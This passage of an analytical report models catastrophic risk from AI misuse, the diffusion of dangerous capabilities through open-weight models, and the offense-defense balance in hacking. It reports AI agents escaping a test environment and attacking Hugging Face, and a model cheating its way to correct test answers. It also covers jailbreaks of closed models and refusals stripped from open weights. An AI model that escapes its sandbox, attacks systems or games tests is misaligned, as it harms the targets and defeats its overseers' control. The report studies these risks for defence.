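In the model, the number of attempts doesn't depend on the success rate, but if terrorists avoid methods that usually fail, a method that starts to work will attract more of them. Suppose AI raises the success rate in the first example from one in ten to one in two, and the better odds triple the number of attempts. The higher success rate alone would raise the hazard from 1% to 5%, and the extra attempts would raise it to 15%. The same effect helps defenders, because a defense that makes attacks fail also discourages people from trying.

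Attempt rates can change quickly. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. These attacks were nowhere near catastrophic, and cartels have different aims from an apocalyptic cult, but the increase shows how fast a new method can catch on.

Actors also differ in how likely they are to try. A single capable person with a one-in-ten chance of trying each year adds, on average, as many attempts as the other 100,000 in the example combined. If a handful of people account for most of the danger, an average over the whole group is a poor measure of it.

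Sotos says that a spread of values for P around the same average would make survival less likely. That is true of differences between actors, but uncertainty about the average itself raises the estimated chance of survival. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 45%, almost all of it from the possibility that the hazard is 0.01%. Using the average of the two rates would give less than 1%.

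People with the capability may also be more restrained, because years of training and supervision might screen out unstable people and a career gives those who remain something to lose. Suppose 100,000 specialists each have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of trying, and AI then gives the same capability to a million less carefully selected people, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The number of actors grows elevenfold, but attempts increase about a hundredfold. If the newcomers are less skilled and succeed a tenth as often, the hazard still rises elevenfold.

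Training doesn't guarantee restraint, though. Moodie (2009) reports that the FBI held Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an American army biodefense institute, responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* describes terrorists as often well educated. So competence probably makes an attempt less likely but doesn't rule it out.

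Motives also change over time. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* quotes the analyst Brian Jenkins, who once held that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" and later concluded that they wanted both. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* reports that most of those behind recent mass violence in the United States belong to no organization, and that shared resentment and a fascination with violence motivate them more than political beliefs do. Such people have no supporters to alienate, so they lack one of the usual reasons for restraint.

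More extremists need not mean more attempts at catastrophe. A 2026 RUSI commentary on counterterrorism describes a jihadist threat that has spread since 2001, with Islamic State branches from Lake Chad to Afghanistan. Yet Zelin (2026) notes that jihadi groups have not carried out a directed mass-casualty attack in the United States since 9/11. Most of these fighters are presumably fighting local wars.

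States are easier to deter than terrorists because a state that attacks can expect retaliation, while terrorists usually "lack a return address" (NDU Press, 2018). If a weapon spreads from a few governments to many anonymous groups, the number of capable actors (N) grows and the average actor becomes harder to deter.

Finally, actors influence one another. A plot that needs many people is easier to discover because its members have to recruit and communicate. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI to let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence more effectively, which would leave fewer chances to catch them. If one attacker finds a way past a shared defense and publishes it, the success rate rises for all attackers at once. But if they all rely on the same flawed method, ten attempts may be no more dangerous than one.

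### Malice

Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of terrorist attacks. They are less sure about severity, because AI can help with a plan without removing the physical barriers to carrying it out. They judge only the direction of change, not its size, and their conclusions depend on attackers getting access to sufficiently capable systems.

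There is already some evidence that terrorists find AI useful. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using leading AI systems to make weapons more effective, study failed attacks and improve their security. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander said. The article also cites a US Government Accountability Office test in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. None of the cases in the interviews was a catastrophe, so they are better evidence of how AI helps ordinary attacks than of the value of s for a global catastrophe.

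In a "pre-mortem", people imagine a future failure and work backward to its causes. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They finish with two scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

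Predictions like these can test whether people understand the route to an attack, and so where to put safeguards. They can't establish the yearly rate, because an account of the first attack could be accurate whether it happens next year or in fifty years. The focus on mistakes does show that N depends partly on choices, since a decision about how to release a model can add or remove many capable actors without changing anyone's motives.

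### Careless developers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes "incautious" actors in its definition of misuse, since someone can cause a catastrophe with AI by accident. For careless developers, counting risky activities is better than counting people. Suppose 20 developers each carry out 50 risky experiments or deployments a year, one in 10,000 of these causes a serious accident, and one accident in ten escapes containment. The hazard is again 1% a year, even though there are only 20 actors and none of them intends harm.

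The threat of punishment does little to stop an accident, but it can make developers more careful beforehand. Unlike attackers, developers also have reasons to prevent accidents, and they can learn from small failures. But this part of the hazard could persist even with no malicious actors, because accidents don't require intent. Competition could make it worse if the least careful developers move fastest.

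### AI systems acting without authorization

Sotos suggests that machine intelligences could count toward E if they have the means to end civilization. But counting every copy of a model as an independent actor would be misleading, because the copies share the same training and probably many of the same dispositions.

Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of being willing to attempt a catastrophe, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success. Ten new models a year then create a yearly risk of about 1%, whether each runs as a thousand copies or a million. More copies could still raise the success rate by working together, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *A 25 años del 11S nuevos riesgos y fragilidades* (Pacheco, 2026) reports that those agents exchanged some 70,000 messages.

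Kempkey and colleagues don't put numbers on loss of control because they think the mechanisms are too speculative. But they suggest that smaller wars could increase the danger, because governments might deploy AI systems before they are safe or let them make decisions that weakened institutions no longer can.

Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence in the near term. If they are right, the number of actors hardly matters at first, because a single developer would be enough to cause it. Even if the first developer kept control of its system, the number would matter later, because others might build such a system without the same precautions.

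## How fast do dangerous AI capabilities become cheap and widely available?

New actors can gain a dangerous AI capability by training a model that has it or by obtaining one that someone else has trained. Training gets cheaper every year, but if costs fall threefold a year, someone with $1 million would have to wait about four years to repeat a $100 million training run. Someone who can download a comparable model may wait only a few months. That shorter wait is the frontier lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a widely available one.

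### Falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how the cost of training affects who can build what. A developer spends i dollars on training. The price of hardware determines how many computing operations that money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations yield:

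performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors benefit from this as well, so they stay ahead while everyone else catches up with where they used to be. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these investors will probably discover dangerous capabilities first, and that the capabilities will then spread.

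Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train the first model with some dangerous capability. If the cost of matching it falls threefold a year, it will be about $410,000 after five years. If the cost falls sixfold a year, it will be about $13,000, which many individuals could pay. More generally, a capability that first costs C comes within a budget of B after

ln(C/B) / ln(k) years,

where k is the factor by which costs fall each year. For a budget of $1 million, the wait is 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate.

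The examples that Pilz and colleagues collected suggest that the cost of achieving a given AI capability falls by a factor of three to four each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an almost fourfold drop each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months, while AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together, these trends cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

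More recent figures from the research organization Epoch AI allow a rough check. Epoch combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index and estimates the computation used to train many of the models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the index, compared with GPT-4's 126, and took about a sixth of the computation to train. That is a nearly threefold reduction in computation per year, and any fall in hardware prices would lower the cost further.

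Another pair of models suggests a much faster rate. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about one-eleventh of the computation. But Epoch AI labels its computation figure for GPT-5 speculative, and a single pair can't establish a trend, so sixfold a year remains a fast scenario rather than a measured rate. A follower can also save effort by training on a leader's outputs (distillation). That would distort an estimate of technical progress, but how a follower saves effort makes little difference to the spread of danger.

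### How far behind are open-weight models?

If the developer or a close competitor publishes its model's weights, few people need to repeat the training run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model on its index and counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better.

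"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month estimate may understate the lag.

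For hacking, the most detailed study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trailed closed models by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

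AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Someone with technical training but little knowledge of security could do the easiest, while the hardest usually take a specialist with ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model released almost seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

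These lags measure how old a model was when an open-weight model matched it, so we can't use them to predict how soon open-weight models will match a newer one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 was well short of both models.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 that August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced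 that Mythos Preview could. In their test on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. This difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* gives a more independent estimate, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking.

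| Measured by | Abilities | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

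All of these lags are well under a year, but they show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor how people use the model, screen requests, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines. People with the weights can also often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing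 models, lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions with their refusals removed.

A developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the model may still be able to use that knowledge if someone supplies it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answers. Nobody has yet tested how much worse such a model would do on complex real-world tasks than a model that has the knowledge.

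SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

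CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an exploit without a stated malicious purpose. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on how a request sounds than on what it would achieve. CAISI tested only what people can get by prompting the model, though, and someone who runs it privately can remove the refusals.

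Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. Unlike developers of open models, xAI and Google can repair the only version the public can use.

Publishing the weights of a dangerous model therefore increases N, the number of capable actors, and the developer cannot later reverse the increase. Existing copies would survive a change of policy, the developer's bankruptcy or a law that banned further releases. Theft could have the same effect if the thief shared the weights.

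Permanence also helps defenders, who can rely on a model that no company can alter or withdraw. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They also claimed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the opposite was at least as likely. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objects that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

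### What slows the spread

Frontier training runs have become more expensive even as each level of performance has become cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train the largest models doubled about every six months from 2010. If costs fall threefold a year, every tenfold increase in a run's starting cost adds 2.1 years to the wait before others can repeat it on a given budget, so a $1 billion run would take 6.3 years to fall to $1 million. Leaders may also keep their best algorithms secret, and large training runs need skilled engineers, who learn much of what they know by practice and can't easily write it down.

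These obstacles hold back people who want to train their own models. But if even one capable developer overcomes them and publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use that model without training their own. Rising costs would slow the spread much more if they made every company unwilling to publish its weights.

The low prices of open-weight models can also be misleading. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and a model that is cheap per token can be expensive per completed task if it uses more tokens or fails more often. On average, a $1 attempt that works 2% of the time costs $50 per success, while a $10 attempt that works half the time costs $20 per success.

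AISI partly avoids this problem by comparing costs on tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. But this leaves out the hardest tasks, where failures matter most. In the simulated network, a full-length run cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro didn't get as far, and a low price doesn't help if the model can't complete the attack. When open-weight models do have a capability, the cost of using it can be modest. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

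Hardware is another barrier, though probably a temporary one. The strongest open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware reports that running GLM-5.3 at a workable level would take enormous computing power, and CAISI used data-center chips in the cloud to test GLM-5.2. An attacker can rent such chips too, but the provider might notice. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

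Dangerous capabilities may spread more slowly than the measured lags suggest. The best reason to think so is that benchmark scores tend to overstate how capable open-weight models are. On a public test of software engineering, CAISI scored the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On an unpublished test, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. When the company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, the model reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

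Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how wide the gap between open-weight and closed models can be and how quickly it can close. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models, although Moonshot claimed that it outperformed some leading closed models in certain categories. The Decoder describes Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model at the time. Yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome, it never managed to run any code it chose, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. About a month after Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits for Chrome.

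Open models have also become more useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have earned Anthropic its revenue.

Even a fully capable model does not make all its users equally dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field. They are probably also better at spotting a model's mistakes. So N should count the people who could carry out an attack with the model's help, who may be far fewer than the people who download it.

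### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

An open-weight model can match an older frontier model while remaining far behind the newest one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's general abilities after 3.4 months, scoring 51 on a widely used index. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

For a lasting hazard, the spread of a fixed capability matters more than how far ahead the leaders are. Suppose a certain level of ability is enough for a small group to cause a catastrophe. Once open-weight models reach that level, N includes everyone able to use them for that purpose, even if the leaders keep their lead.

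A longer lag does little by itself to change the long-run risk. Suppose wide availability brings a 1% yearly hazard that no defense ever reduces. If the capability becomes widely available four months after it first appears, the chance of a catastrophe within a century of that first appearance is 63.1%. If the lag is two years, it is 62.5%.

Defenders can use the gap between frontier and weaker models to lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Anthropic tried this by first giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Such a head start, or adaptation buffer, reduces the hazard permanently only if people install the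 repairs and the repairs keep working. It helps less where even a superior model offers little protection, which Pilz and colleagues fear may be true of biotechnology.

Advancing AI can also produce one dangerous capability after another, as in Sotos's argument about biology. Suppose each capability becomes widely available six months after it first appears, but an adequate defense takes two years from that first appearance, leaving the world exposed for 18 months. If a new capability appears every three years, there are safe periods in between, but if one appears every year, the exposures overlap and the world is never fully protected.

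## When attackers and defenders both grow stronger, who gains?

Better AI for defenders lowers the hazard only if it lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds. Attackers get better AI too, so the effect on s depends on how the two improvements combine. In the simple models of invasions and hacking in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), increasing both sides' investments together first helps attackers and then defenders.

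### Two measures of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, which gives the result an attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D).

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, which can be in money or in capabilities, such as the number of troops. S is the attacker's success, which could be the territory an army captures or whether an attack works, and E[S] is its expected value.

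They derive two measures of the balance from this function. "Ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. If the defender spends $6 million and the attacker needs $2 million, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two investments, for example when both sides spend the same amount.

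Both measures can change as spending grows. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line left such a gap along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited it in the Second World War. An older definition assumes that scale makes no difference, so if $3 million of offense is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, $6 million must be just enough to overcome $2 million.

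### A hundred flaws

The hacking model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. It assumes that each side finds flaws at random, that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left, and that no new flaws appear. If N is now the number of flaws, not the number of capable actors, the attacker can expect to hold

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

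zero days. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defender has missed.

Suppose there are 100 flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and the attacker and defender make the same effort. At 10 units each, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has, on average, found one of them, which leaves nine zero days, or flaws only the attacker knows about. The attacker has 25 zero days at 50 units each, nine at 90 and none at 100. The ratio of the defender's effort to the effort the attacker needs to expect one zero day also rises and then falls. The attacker needs 1.1 units against a defender's 10, 2 against 50, 10 against 90 and 100 against 99.

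Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, extra effort helps the attacker because the two sides tend to find different flaws ("gap exploitation"). Later it helps the defender, who has found so many of the flaws that few gaps remain ("defensive saturation"). The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that defensive searching achieves little because defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers know about. In the model, this holds when both sides search a little but not when both search a lot.

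Ground invasions follow the same pattern. Suppose an attacker could strike a border at ten points, only one unit of troops fits at each point, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage at a point to break through. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point, faces a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and nobody gets through.

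AI matters here because running more copies of a program costs little, so both sides can increase their effort enormously. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automating the search for software flaws would, other things equal, favor attackers at first and defenders in the long run. But if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case where they find the same flaws in the same order, a defender who matches the attacker's effort leaves no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect ambiguous.

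Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term gains for offense and a long-term advantage for defense, but for a different reason. It argues that AI is strong at the fast, accurate detection that defense requires but weak at the creativity and deception that hacking requires. The claim about hacking looks less convincing now that even open-weight models can build complete exploits without human help.

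### Missiles and other defenses that leak

Growth eventually favors defenders only if they can protect every point of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense. In a standard model of an attack on a ship, the defender divides D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

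E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If interceptors work 90% of the time and the defender fires two at each missile, 1% of the missiles get through, which is one out of 100 or 100 out of 10,000. Doubling both arsenals doubles the number that get through, and that number can grow without limit.

The defender would have to surround the ship with almost a wall of interceptors to saturate the attack, and the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think missile defense probably favors offense at every scale. They find saturation more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, though they call it "far from certain".

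If a defense always lets 1% of attacks through, s in the hazard formula stays at 1%, and the hazard grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A central question is therefore whether other AI-enabled attacks are more like missile attacks or more like attacks on a fixed stock of software flaws. The model does not resolve this, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and most forms of terrorism to future work.

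### When one success is enough

The hacking model counts how many zero days an attacker holds, but for some harms a single one may be enough. Suppose each side finds one more of the 100 flaws with each unit of effort. By this reference's arithmetic, the chance that the attacker holds at least one zero day is 99% when both sides make one unit of effort, above 99.9% at every level from 2 to 98, 99% again at 99, and zero only at 100. For such harms, reducing the attacker's zero days from 25 to nine barely helps the defender.

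This is the extreme case, because most flaws don't lead to a catastrophe. If each zero day independently had a 1% chance of leading to one, 25 of them would create a 22% chance of catastrophe, and nine would create a chance of about 9%. So partial coverage helps when attacks are unreliable, but stopping a reliable attack that needs only one opening requires almost complete coverage.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a defender facing a finite number of openings for attack will eventually close them all if each one always has some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work, and later changes don't undo them. If the number of openings keeps growing without end, the defender may still close each one eventually, but at least one will always remain open.

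Cost may also prevent saturation. CNAS, an American think tank, points out that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computation to run (CNAS, 2025). Defenders may be unable to afford to use them on everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to use them against one part.

### When new flaws keep appearing

Garfinkel and Dafoe say the balance would decisively favor defenders if their tools found a large majority of the flaws in their systems, faster than new ones appeared. The illustration below is this report's own and shows what could happen if new flaws never stop appearing.

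Suppose developers introduce 100 serious flaws a year. Attackers find each flaw at rate a and defenders at rate d, where a rate of 1 means that finding it takes a year on average. (Both letters had other meanings in the hazard formulas above.) If the two searches are independent and flaws don't get easier or harder to find with age, attackers find a share

a/(a + d)

of the flaws first. When both rates are 1, the share is half. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, it is 10/(10 + 10), which is still half. Equal improvement leaves the share the same, but it shortens the time for which attackers can use each flaw. If defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it, that time averages 1/d years.

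We can turn this into a hazard by assuming that each flaw attackers find first has a one in 50,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe if they have time to use it. The last two columns compare attackers who can strike immediately with attackers who need another month.

| Speed of both sides | Flaws attackers find first, per year | Average time each stays usable | Yearly hazard, immediate attack | Yearly hazard, attack takes a month |
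|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 1 year | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 10 times faster | 50 | 5 weeks | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 100 times faster | 50 | 4 days | 0.1% | 0.00002% |

Whether the yearly hazard can fall to near zero depends on whether some step in an attack stays slow while defenders get faster. If attackers can strike immediately, the hazard never falls below 0.1% a year, however good both sides become. If an attack includes a month of work that AI can't shorten, such as obtaining equipment, the hazard almost disappears. But if AI speeds up this work as much as it speeds up the searching, the hazard stays at 0.09%.

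Defenders could also remove the floor by improving faster than attackers. If they started level and the ratio of d to a doubled every two years, the chance that a catastrophe ever happened would be about 0.4%. The lead has to keep growing, because defenders who stayed nine times faster would reduce the share that attackers find first to 10% and the hazard to 0.02%, where it would remain.

Defenders have another advantage because they can search software before they release it. A month of private searching removes as much risk as delaying the attack by a month, so the last column of the table applies here too. Searching before release helps less if some flaws are much harder to find than others. If one flaw in a hundred takes both sides a hundred times longer to find, those few flaws create a hazard of about 0.001% a year even when both sides are a hundred times faster. That is about forty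 times the hazard from all the other flaws.

Finally, the hazard would fall if developers introduced fewer flaws. AI could increase or reduce the number of flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products to defend, but thinks it may also help people design less vulnerable systems.

### Slow steps in defense

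The illustration assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) points out that defenders have to test a repair, distribute it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, defenders may fall further behind because these other steps will still take as long.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modeled this race between patching and exploitation. If both sides could write exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without such technology, according to a summary from their research center, CSET. This equal progress would help attackers because people would still be slow to install the patches. Installing patches five times as fast would help defenders, reducing the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities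 by about a quarter.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which each attacker who exploits a flaw draws in others and defenders patch flaws in the order they discover them. It also assumes that new flaws keep arriving, and it derives the same formula for the share that attackers find first. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of the number of attackers is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity, which is the rate at which they can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones arrive.

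For example, if defenders take two weeks on average to discover a flaw, the average number of exploits becomes infinite once the number of attackers using it grows about 2.7-fold every two weeks. Most flaws would still cause limited harm, but a few would go unnoticed for so long that they would dominate the average. The real supply of attackers is limited, and Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers who lose interest over time. They find that equal proportional gains from AI for attackers and defenders do not necessarily preserve security. In their example, patching speeds up enough, but discovery does not keep up with the growth in attackers. A defender with a fixed total capacity does best when its discovery rate equals its spare patching capacity.

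### Limits to a defender's lead

Pilz and colleagues suggest that stronger models could give defenders a head start, but that head start protects people only as long as higher performance improves the defense.

Suppose defenders find flaws nine times as fast as attackers, so attackers find 10% of them first. If finding flaws has a maximum speed and defenders have already reached it, attackers will keep improving until they reach it too. Their share then rises to 50%, and the hazard from immediate attacks grows fivefold, even if defenders still have the better model.

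A ceiling helps defenders when the stock of flaws is fixed, because a defender who has found them all is safe from any attacker, but it hurts defenders who depend on being faster or cleverer than attackers.

### Does the attacker's advantage compound?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) are more pessimistic about attacks on financial institutions that rely on the same AI model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they argue that offense has the advantage in the worst, irreversible attacks, and that this advantage compounds as AI improves. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

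The argument rests on a difference between two kinds of defense. Monitoring has to keep up with the attacker's current capability. If that capability grows at a yearly rate g and the defender discounts future costs at a rate r, the total cost of monitoring is

c/(r − g),

where c is the yearly cost at the start. With their illustrative values of 0.5 for c and 10% for r, monitoring costs 5 units if attackers never improve and 50 if they improve by 9% a year. As g approaches 10%, the cost grows without limit. Removing a dangerous option altogether, for instance by taking away an AI agent's authority to make certain payments, costs 2 units once and works against every future attacker.

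"Compounds" means that monitoring keeps getting more expensive compared with removing the danger, not that attackers win everywhere. Partial protections make a catastrophe harder without ruling it out. Their advantage over monitoring grows without limit only if more capable attackers find no new routes to a catastrophe. If attackers do find new routes, the hazard either falls toward zero or grows without limit, depending on the starting point and on how fast defenders close routes compared with how fast attackers open them.

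The model has a single attacker and no randomness, and Nagaraj and Lee did not calibrate its numbers to any real system. For the cost comparison, it also assumes that the attacker's capability grows exponentially. The most important assumption for this question is that a unit of monitoring never gets cheaper. If AI reduced the cost of monitoring at the same rate as the attacker improved, the total cost would stay at 5 units, however fast that rate was. The total compounds because the model lets the attacker improve while the cost of each unit of monitoring stays fixed.

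Their distinction is still useful for understanding a hazard floor, because a defense that permanently removes an attacker's option doesn't have to keep ahead of that attack every year. But it applies only where someone can remove the option, as when a bank limits what its AI agents are allowed to do. Nobody can simply remove people's susceptibility to a new virus.

### Does a technology have a fixed balance?

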